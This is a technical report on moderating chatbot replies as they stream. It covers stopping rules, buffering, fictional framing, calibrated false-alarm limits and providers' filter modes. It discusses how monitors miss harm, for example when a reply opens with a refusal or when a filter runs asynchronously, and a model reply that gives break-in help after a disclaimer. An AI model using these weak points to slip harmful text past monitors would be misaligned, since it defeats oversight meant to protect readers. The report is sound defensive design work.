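But a count of word types and one example don't show that "However" affects where the monitor stops. The training labels never marked conjunctions as harmful, so the monitor will tend to stop at nouns and verbs. "However" can also introduce something harmless, as in "Poaching is illegal. However, few people report it." A proper test would remove the word from harmful replies, or replace it with "Therefore", and measure whether the monitor stops at a different point. It would also measure how often the monitor wrongly stops a harmless reply after "However".

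This monitor catches about half of harmful replies within the first tenth of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%, so a later change in framing could matter in fewer than one in five. Those may include the hardest cases. One reply in the FineHarm dataset answers a user who asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, a way into somebody's email and a healthy breakfast. The model sorts the numbers and writes the poem. It then condemns breaking into email, continues with "However, for the sake of information", and describes how to do it. After that it warns the user not to try, and finishes by suggesting an omelette.

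Declaring this reply safe after the poem, or judging it only by its last paragraph, would miss the harm. The warning changes the tone, but the instructions are still there. Keeping a harmful verdict once it has been reached is therefore right here, although it was a mistake for the birthday message.

Averaging the scores over the whole reply would also fail. If 200 harmless tokens score 0.03 each and the next 20 score 0.95, the average is only 0.11. Lenin and colleagues avoid this by looking only at the latest scores. Their English monitor stops a reply when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two in a row score at least 0.70. However, *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that classifiers tend to treat refusal wording as safe, so an opening refusal may keep even the latest scores low after the reply turns harmful.

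Lenin and colleagues classed 33,431 of the 478,532 replies in their first training corpus (7.0%) as "mixed", meaning that they partly comply and partly refuse. Only 3,122 unsafe replies in the corpus start harmlessly, so at least nine in ten mixed replies must have been either harmless overall or labelled harmful from the first token. A partial refusal evidently doesn't prove that harm is coming. They assembled the corpus for training, so it doesn't show how often chatbots refuse and then comply in ordinary use.

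Replies that both refuse and help may be uncommon, since the reasoning models that Ri and colleagues tested usually committed early to one or the other. However, the researchers classified each finished answer as a refusal or not, and a mixed reply doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Stories that begin as stories

An opening frame can change how people understand each later word as it arrives. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, played short Dutch stories to students and recorded their brain responses. In one story, a psychotherapist talks to a patient with emotional problems, who is a sailor in half of the versions and a yacht in the other half.

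"Yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence. By the third sentence, the difference at this word had disappeared, but a small difference remained at the verb "consoled", as if listeners expected the yacht to come next but hadn't quite accepted it as somebody to console. By the fifth sentence, the difference at the verb had disappeared too.

In a second experiment, 42 students heard a story about a peanut that sings about a girl it has just met. The fifth sentence described the peanut as either "salted" or "in love". "Salted" produced the larger N400, even though real peanuts are often salted and never in love. Within a few sentences, the story had made the impossible description easier to process than the ordinary one.

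This differs from a joke or a late "said Ben", where the reader has to replace an initial interpretation. Listeners who already knew the story was set in a cartoon world had no such interpretation to replace by the fifth sentence. A monitor that receives the whole story so far has the same advantage if it uses the context.

Still, the students were accepting odd text rather than offensive text, and a story might not remove the early brain response to insulting words that Struiksma and colleagues measured. A strong context can also make people miss things that don't fit it. Nieuwland and Van Berkum describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people listening to realistic stories briefly failed to notice when an object replaced a familiar human character. A monitor that relies on a story's context might likewise miss a passage that doesn't belong there, such as a working set of instructions.

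A label given before a text begins can change how people read it. Zwaan (1991) gave two groups the same texts, telling one group they were news and the other they were literature. The literature group read more slowly and remembered the exact wording better. In *Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension*, Zwaan (1994) found the same differences, and also found that the literature group remembered the situation described in the text less well.

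These readers may not have cared whether the events were real. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave people one of four short stories, labelled as either fiction or based on true events. In a final sample of 1,742 people, the label made no detectable difference to how they read the story or how absorbed they were in it. Hartung and colleagues suggest that Zwaan's readers were responding to what they expect of a newspaper or a novel, and that whether the text was true mattered little. Since all four texts were written as literary stories, readers may have treated them as literature under either label.

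None of these readers had to decide whether a text was harmful. A moderator who must decide has much more reason to care whether a threat is real.

We can calculate how useful an early label is to a monitor. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the line "I'll let your tyres down tonight", and the line is a real threat in 900 of them and part of a story in the other 100.

- If the stories identify themselves only at the end, the score at that line is 0.90 for every post, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 stops all 100 stories.
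- If 60 of the stories begin with "From my novel" and no real threat does, the monitor can let those 60 through. The score for unlabelled posts rises to 900/940, or 0.96, so the other 40 stories look slightly more like threats than before.
- If 30 of the real threats carry the label too, a labelled post has a 30 in 90 chance of being a threat. The label then lowers the score to 0.33, not to zero.

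An early label therefore helps most writers of fiction, but a monitor should treat it as evidence and not as a guarantee.

### Villains, methods and real neighbours

The main argument for leniency towards fiction is that depicting something isn't endorsing it. A novelist needs characters who lie, threaten and insult people, and readers don't normally take a villain's opinions for the author's. Designers of interactive stories may even use stereotyped characters to question or subvert the stereotypes, as Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) point out in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*.

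Koenitz and colleagues' benchmark tests AI tools on tasks such as writing dialogue, inventing characters' histories and building whole games. The researchers list "overzealous safety filters" among the tools' limitations. The filters blocked harmless creative prompts, in some cases until the prompt was marked as fictitious. The label evidently affected those filters, but a writer shouldn't have to add it to a harmless request. The finding doesn't show how often a filter would wrongly stop a story in progress, because these filters acted on the request and the benchmark also covers images, music and video.

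The case against exempting all fiction is that some of its content can have the same effects outside the story. Readers can use a working break-in method whether it appears in a character's speech or in a quotation. A writer can accuse a real neighbour of theft by giving a fictional bicycle thief the neighbour's name and address. And if someone copies a villain's speech out of a novel and posts it alone, it loses the context that made it harmless.

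These arguments mostly concern different kinds of content, so a policy can accommodate both. The policy behind HaloGuard 2.0 comes close to doing so. Under it, a reply's label depends on its content, so harm that appears after a role-play opening still counts. But the policy also allows replies on dangerous subjects that stay at a permitted level of detail. A sentence saying a burglar "had the lock open in a minute" would presumably pass, because it doesn't explain how. Most plots need the reader to know only that the burglar got in. The arguments do conflict in genres that value technical accuracy, where the details that make a scene convincing may also be usable as instructions.

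The intent rule that Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested suits threats and insults better. Under that rule, a story can pass if it shows a threat without approving of it, but even a fictional story may not pass if it celebrates the threat.

The kind of content also determines whether a monitor has to wait for the ending.

| In the story | Does the fictional frame change the verdict? | When can a monitor decide? |
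|---|---|---|
| One character threatens another | Usually | As soon as it is clear that this is a story |
| The narrator voices a prejudice | It depends on how the story treats it | Perhaps only at the end |
| A character explains a working break-in method | No | When the method becomes usable, or before |
| The thief has a real neighbour's name and address | Not necessarily | Perhaps never from the text alone |

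A prejudiced narrator is the hardest of these cases for a streaming monitor to judge. He may sound reasonable for many pages before events prove him wrong, and the author may want readers to trust him at first. Knowing from the first line that the text is fiction isn't enough to judge it, because it may be unclear until the last scene whether the story endorses his prejudice.

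## What should a system do while it is unsure about an unfinished text?

A system that is unsure about a text can let it through, stop it, hold back the newest words, check them more closely, replace the rest of the text, or withdraw words already on the screen. Lenin and colleagues describe a design for HaloGuard 2.0 in which the monitor only supplies a signal and the application around it chooses the action.

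| Action | Cost if the finished text is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release the words | None | Readers or other people suffer the harm |
| Hold them back | The reader waits | The reader waits |
| Check more closely | The operator pays for the check, and the reader may wait | The same |
| Stop | The reader loses the rest of the answer | Harmful words already on the screen stay there |
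| Replace the rest | The reader gets a different and perhaps worse answer | The operator pays for a second answer |
| Withdraw words already shown | The reader loses an answer and may trust the service less | The reader may already have read the words |

False stops and misses often hurt different people. A user whose answer breaks off halfway notices and can complain. If a chatbot explains how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the user is satisfied, and the neighbour who is harmed will probably never learn where the method came from. An operator who adjusts a monitor in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false stops and is likely to make the monitor too lenient.

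### How much evidence to require

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops a reply once it has flagged $k$ tokens as suspicious, whether or not they are next to each other. Raising $k$ increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for filtering what children read and a larger one for customer service, where interruptions annoy people.

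Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 1,265 harmless replies for every 1,000 harmful ones, so these scores translate into numbers of errors.

| | Small $k$ | Large $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 1,000 harmful replies | 10 | 90 |
| False stops among 1,265 harmless replies | 189 | 19 |

Raising $k$ avoids 170 false stops and causes 80 more misses, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false stop. Everyday traffic has a much larger share of harmless replies. At the 3.66% base rate that Mishra and colleagues found, the same change would avoid about 44 false stops for each extra miss, if the two error rates stayed the same. An operator who picks $k$ on a balanced test set will probably pick one that is too small for live use.

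Stopping after a set number of flags also penalises long replies. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 200 harmless tokens, at random, and stops a reply at the fourth flag. It would stop 2% of harmless 200-token replies and nearly three quarters of harmless 1,000-token replies. Counting only flags in the latest 50 tokens would reduce the share of 1,000-token replies stopped to about 1%.

Requiring more flags also lets the reader see more harmful text. In FineHarm's harmful replies, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, roughly seven in ten of their words are labeled harmful. A monitor that requires ten flags would then let through about 14 words of the harmful sentences.

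The English version of HaloGuard 2.0 instead stops a reply after one score of at least 0.975 or two in a row of at least 0.70. Scores of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.40 would not stop a reply, but 0.30, 0.72 and 0.75 would. Lenin and colleagues chose two conditions because a single moderate threshold reacts to isolated spikes, while a rule that needs a long run of high scores can't stop a very short reply. For example, a harmful reply to someone asking whether it is safe to drive home after five pints may be just "Yes". Such replies are rare in test sets, so a rule that misses all of them can still get a good F1. The multilingual version needs three tokens in a row at 0.675 or more, so it can't catch a reply of one or two tokens.

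Neither condition removes the underlying errors. Across the six English tests combined, the English version wrongly stopped 14.3% of harmless replies and missed 19.5% of harmful ones.

### Holding text back

Under both rules, the reader sees everything between the onset and the stop. If operators can't accept this for the most severe kinds of harm, Lenin and colleagues advise them to hold back a short stretch of text, called a *buffer*, before displaying it.

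*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) treats each release of text as irreversible, so the check has to come first. One example uses a made-up rule that blocks any text containing both of the words "color" and "shape". When the text so far ends in "color", the match is provisional, because the next letter may turn the word into "colors". Frost's program drops the match if that happens. But if both conditions hold at the end of a piece of text, the program blocks that piece at once, so even this simple word filter can wrongly stop a text that the next letter would have cleared.

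Frost also points out that a monitor can't rely on a fixed window of recent text, because the two halves of a forbidden pattern may be too far apart to fit in it. Even if a service holds back only 50 tokens, its monitor has to keep track of the text before them.

If a service holds back $B$ tokens, the chatbot writes $v$ tokens a second and the check takes $c$ seconds, the first words appear late by

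$$\frac{B}{v} + c$$

Holding back 50 tokens delays the text by half a second if the model writes 100 tokens a second, or by two and a half seconds if it writes 20, plus the time the check takes. If the buffer moves along with the text, the reader waits mainly at the start, because the service can release the held words as soon as the reply is complete and checked.

The next table compares this delay with the distance between alarming words and the words that reverse them, counting four tokens for every three words.

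| Text | Distance to the reversal | Delay at 100 tokens a second | Delay at 20 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is a lazy fool, according to Ben" | 3 words | 0.04 s | 0.2 s |
| The sentence about the neighbour, from "thief" to "wrote" | 12 words | 0.16 s | 0.8 s |
| Mum's birthday message, from "live" to "cake" | 21 words | 0.28 s | 1.4 s |
| A post that takes back an accusation 300 words later | 300 words | 4 s | 20 s |
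| A novel that discredits its narrator after 80,000 words | 80,000 words | 18 min | 89 min |

A 50-token buffer is long enough for the first three, but only if the monitor can still change its verdict on the held words. A monitor with a latched verdict that flags "fool" will stop the text there even if nobody has seen the word yet. Adding a buffer to such a monitor prevents leaks but does not reduce false stops.

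*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by judging the text only at the end of each sentence. The chatbot writes into a hidden buffer, and the service displays each sentence only after the monitor has approved the text up to that point. The monitor therefore receives the late "said Ben", the English "nobody" and the German "nicht" before it has to judge the text. Waiting for the end of a sentence doesn't help when the attribution comes in the next one.

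The monitor was trained on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, labelled "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". "Uncertain" is similar to the inconclusive verdict in runtime verification, written as a question mark, and the operator decides whether the system should then keep reading or intervene. The tests reduce the monitor's output to a yes or no, so they don't show how much the "uncertain" verdict helps.

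Checking a reply sentence by sentence needn't slow it much. Yu and colleagues simulated replies of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the chatbot for every check made the reply finish 576 milliseconds later. Checking each piece while the chatbot wrote the next one delayed the finish by only 36 milliseconds, at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. The first words still can't be shown until their whole piece is written and checked, which takes about 0.14 seconds at 100 tokens a second and 0.54 at 20.

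Averaged over five test sets, the monitor flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. On one of the sets, WildGuardTest, adding partial replies to the training data raised the share of harmful replies flagged within two sentences from 61% to 89%. However, the two sentences are counted from the start of the reply, not from the onset of harm, so an alarm before any harm has appeared counts as a success. This favors a monitor that predicts harm from the prompt. The false alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

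A slow monitor can cancel the benefit of checking in parallel. When HaloGuard 2.0 handles 64 replies at once, each step takes 23.7 milliseconds. That averages 0.37 milliseconds per token across all the replies, but at one token per step the monitor keeps up with only about 42 tokens a second in each reply. To keep up with a chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second, it would have to read several tokens per step or run faster. Lenin and colleagues expect that a standard optimisation they didn't apply would make it substantially faster when it handles a single reply.

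### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

An operator can also start from an acceptable error rate and work back to a threshold. Schirmer and colleagues do this with finished texts that already have labels. They run the monitor over the harmless ones and choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of harmless texts, $\hat{R}$ is the share of them that would set off an alarm at any point, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 harmless texts and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most 49 false alarms. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the next text being unlucky, and it also sets a minimum amount of data. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 harmless texts, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

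The limit covers all the checks on a text together. It doesn't require the score to be a true probability, as the guarantees for calibrated forecasts do. The limit holds on average over the sets of labelled texts that the operator might have collected. A stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence, but needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

Both versions assume that the labelled texts and the live ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A new chatbot, a different group of users or a new monitor can break this assumption. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

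The limit is also an average over all kinds of harmless text. Suppose one harmless text in 20 quotes an insult in order to object to it, and the monitor stops 60% of those texts and 2% of the rest. It then stops 4.9% of harmless texts overall, which is within the limit, even though it stops most of the texts that quote insults. An operator who cares about the people writing these texts has to set a separate limit for them, using enough examples of such texts.

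Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of text.

| Texts | What counted as unsafe | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics test | A wrong answer | A model trained to check each step |
| Conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave | A successful attempt | Llama Guard |
| Replies from FineHarm | A harmful reply | The Streaming Content Monitor |

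The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit for both versions of the method. *Power*, which here means recall, was close to 1 on FineHarm but levelled off below 0.8 on the conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the scores, because the Streaming Content Monitor had been trained on FineHarm to judge single tokens, while Llama Guard had no such training for the conversations.

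That is probably part of the reason, but the datasets differ in other ways too. The conversations have several turns, and their labels record how well an attempt succeeded. FineHarm is also unusually easy, because Li and colleagues removed every harmless reply that contained a sentence labelled harmful. The mathematics problems allow a cleaner comparison, because the texts stayed the same and only the score changed. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the step-checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the chatbot's own confidence in its words caught about half. Limiting false alarms therefore does not limit misses, since even a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the limit.

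The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier than a more elaborate statistical test, on average after about half of the steps in the mathematics solutions. But each average includes only the unsafe texts that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the slowly developing ones will look faster.

For severe harm, it makes more sense to limit misses. The same method can do that if it is calibrated on harmful examples, at least 99 of them for a limit of 1%. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates harmful from harmless text. The published version counts an alarm at the last word as a detection, but an alarm that late is no use if a break-in method is already on the screen. When choosing the threshold, an operator could instead count every alarm after the harmful content begins as a miss. The method would still work, because a more sensitive threshold can only make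 alarms earlier.

### How providers moderate streamed answers

Large providers differ in whether they check text before the reader sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. In the default mode, Bedrock holds each piece of a reply until its filter has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces once it finds a problem. AWS warns that readers may see inappropriate text before the filter detects it in this mode, and that the mode can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers.

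The pieces can be short. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks for Bedrock's agents at 50 characters. The first 50 characters of the sentence about the neighbour end at "and somebody o", well before the attribution. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger pieces. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a product that passes replies through Amazon's filter, uses 50 tokens as its example and notes that larger buffers may delay enforcement.

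Microsoft offers a similar choice on Azure, where the default filter buffers text and the asynchronous one doesn't. Buffering visibly delays the text. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, covers complaints that text arrives slowly and in big chunks, and includes a solution some users reported, switching to the asynchronous filter. The switch makes text appear sooner but also lets unchecked words through, which an operator may not realise when fixing what looks like a speed problem.

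OpenAI can return moderation scores with a reply, but if the developer streams the reply, the scores arrive only after the output is complete. A developer who has already displayed the text can then use the scores only to withdraw it or send it for review. OpenAI recommends reviewing the results before showing the output. It also recommends treating the scores as signals rather than automatic blocks, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

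Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through. According to Anthropic's guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer then has to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the stop, or clear the conversation, to avoid more refusals. The guide also recommends showing users a clear message and sending the request to another model.

A false stop can therefore lose the developer much more than half an answer. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but it still charges for that text at the normal rate. If the classifier declines before any output, Anthropic charges only in three categories, chosen because it measures few false positives in them. It acknowledges that harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can trigger the classifiers.

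When a classifier stops a reply, developers can reduce the disruption by having a second model take over. If the reply is being streamed, the second model continues from the words already sent. This is smoother for the reader, but if the last few words were in fact harmful, they stay on the screen. If the developer requested the reply in one piece, the service drops the partial text and the second model starts again. Anthropic normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, so the replacement can continue after the problem has passed.

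### Matching the action to the harm

A system that applies one rule to every kind of harm will act too late on some texts and too early on others. The stopping rules earlier in the report suggest dividing harms by what later words can change.

| Kind of text | While the text is unfinished | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A usable break-in method, a private phone number | Hold text back and stop at a low score, before the harmful part appears | Check the whole text for anything the monitor missed |
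| An insult or a vague threat | Hold it until the end of the sentence, then keep reading | Decide on the whole text, and withdraw it or send it to a reviewer if necessary |
| An accusation against a real person | Hold it longer and check it more closely before release | The same, and publish a correction if readers have seen it |

If 1,000 posts have reached "somebody ought to let his tyres down", with the same odds as in the earlier example, stopping them all causes 300 false stops. Waiting for one more token takes a hundredth of a second, and if the service then stops only the 600 posts that continue with a full stop, the false stops fall to 50. The other 400 posts, 150 of them harmful, go on to the next check, and readers see nothing of them if the service holds each sentence until it ends.

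The same wait would not help once a reply contains a usable break-in method, so the service does better to act before the harmful part begins, even on a forecast that will often be wrong. At a threshold of 0.1, up to nine in ten stops may be false. Many of these will affect people with a legitimate interest in the subject, such as security engineers. Replacing the reply with a more general answer inconveniences them less than cutting it off, and a closer check before stopping, like the second opinion in *FreoStream*, may avoid both.

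Dividing texts by kind of harm is difficult in practice because the monitor has to identify the kind from the same incomplete text. A reply can begin as an insult and turn into instructions. It is safer to run two checks on every text than to sort texts at the start. One check looks for irreversible harm throughout and never withdraws a flag, while the other judges insults and threats and can change its verdict. Running both takes more computation, but a misleading opening then can't prevent the stricter check from running. This matters because if a rule gives some kinds of text more time, people have a reason to make harmful text resemble them.

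Waiting to judge a text while showing it also exposes readers to material that the service may later withdraw. This may be acceptable for a passing insult, but people can go on believing a false accusation after it is withdrawn. Accusations against real people should therefore be held back longer than other text whose assessment may change.

The final check raises the same problem for every text, unless the service holds the whole text until the check is over. Doing so delays short replies only slightly. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second finishes a 160-token reply in 1.6 seconds, and a service for children could reasonably make them wait that long. A 1,000-token reply would take ten seconds, which is harder to justify for ordinary questions.

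A service with a fast chatbot can compromise by displaying the reply more slowly than the chatbot writes it. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 tokens a second and the service displays 20, which is still faster than most people read. A 500-token reply is complete after five seconds, when the reader has seen 100 tokens, so the final check can still keep the other 400 off the screen. But the last words appear only after 25 seconds, which delays people who want to skim or copy the answer. If the chatbot writes only 20 tokens a second, the reader has seen almost the whole reply by the time of the final check.

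Operators can measure some of these drawbacks before they block anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the filter records its results but takes no action. Since every reply is completed, an operator can compare early alarms with the final judgement and count the false stops. But readers see whatever the filter would have blocked. That may be acceptable when the aim is to learn how often apparent insults turn out to be quotations. When the text might contain working break-in methods, the operator should run the filter on stored replies instead.
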